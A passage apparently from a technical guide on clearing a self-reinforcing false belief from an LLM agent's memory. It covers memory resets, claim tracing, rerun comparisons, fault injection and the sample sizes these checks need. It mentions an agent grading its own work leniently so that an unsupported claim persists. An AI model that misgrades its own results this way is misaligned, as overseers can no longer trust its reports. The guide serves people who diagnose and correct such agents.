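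Emptying a memory also removes correct warnings. *AMBER* (2026) compared an agent that adds to its memory with one that overwrites it at each step. In the overwritten memories, an error message was still present two steps later in only 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. After an action was first rejected, the overwriting agent repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that added to its memory.

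Clearing the memory also helps only temporarily if the agent still grades as leniently as before, and it leaves the workspace unchanged, so an old plan or a damaged file there can bring the belief back. A less disruptive option is to run a small share of tasks without memory while the rest continue as usual. If the runs without memory do better, something in the memory is hurting performance. This comparison is slow, because detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% with 80% probability requires nearly 400 tasks with memory and nearly 400 without.

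### When the loop is gone

A reviewer can consider a loop removed when the agent's current claims follow from root observations, its plans no longer depend on the old records, and a contrary observation changes its plan.

Checking the rebuilt summary means tracing each claim to its source. For example, "The parser loses no rows" should lead back to the count of 8,000 rows in and 8,000 out. A claim that leads back only to another summary isn't repaired, even if it is true.

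To check the plans, the reviewer compares reruns from the repaired memory with reruns from a copy that also lacks the archive and the marked traces. If the agent can still reach an old record, the old plan will come up more often with the repaired memory than with the copy. How often it should come up depends on what the reviewer found. If the row count showed that the parser was not at fault, the plan to rewrite it should almost never come up. If 20 runs pass without that plan, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 such runs to bring the limit below 5%.

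If the claim turned out to be unsupported but nobody has refuted it, the repaired memory should lead to the same plan about as often as the clean copy does, rather than never. In the earlier rerun example, the agent planned to rewrite the parser in eight of 20 runs even without the rule, because a parser fault is a reasonable guess. The target there is therefore about 40%. Estimating the difference between the repaired memory and the clean copy to within ten percentage points takes about 185 runs of each, which costs $37 in total at 10 cents a run.

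To test whether the agent responds to evidence, the reviewer makes the parser really drop 40 rows in a copy of the environment. The agent should notice the loss and go back to fixing the parser. If it doesn't, the repair may only have replaced one fixed belief with its opposite. That is more likely if the new memory contains a rule such as "the parser is never at fault". A dated observation of how many rows went in and came out leaves the agent free to change its mind when the count changes.

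Even then, the claim may return when the agent next draws lessons from its traces, so the reviewer has to keep checking for several rounds. If the claim has a 10% chance of returning in each round, the reviewer needs 29 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing it return. The reviewer can shorten the wait by running many copies of the lesson-writing step on the repaired traces and searching the results for any rule that sends the agent to the parser first.
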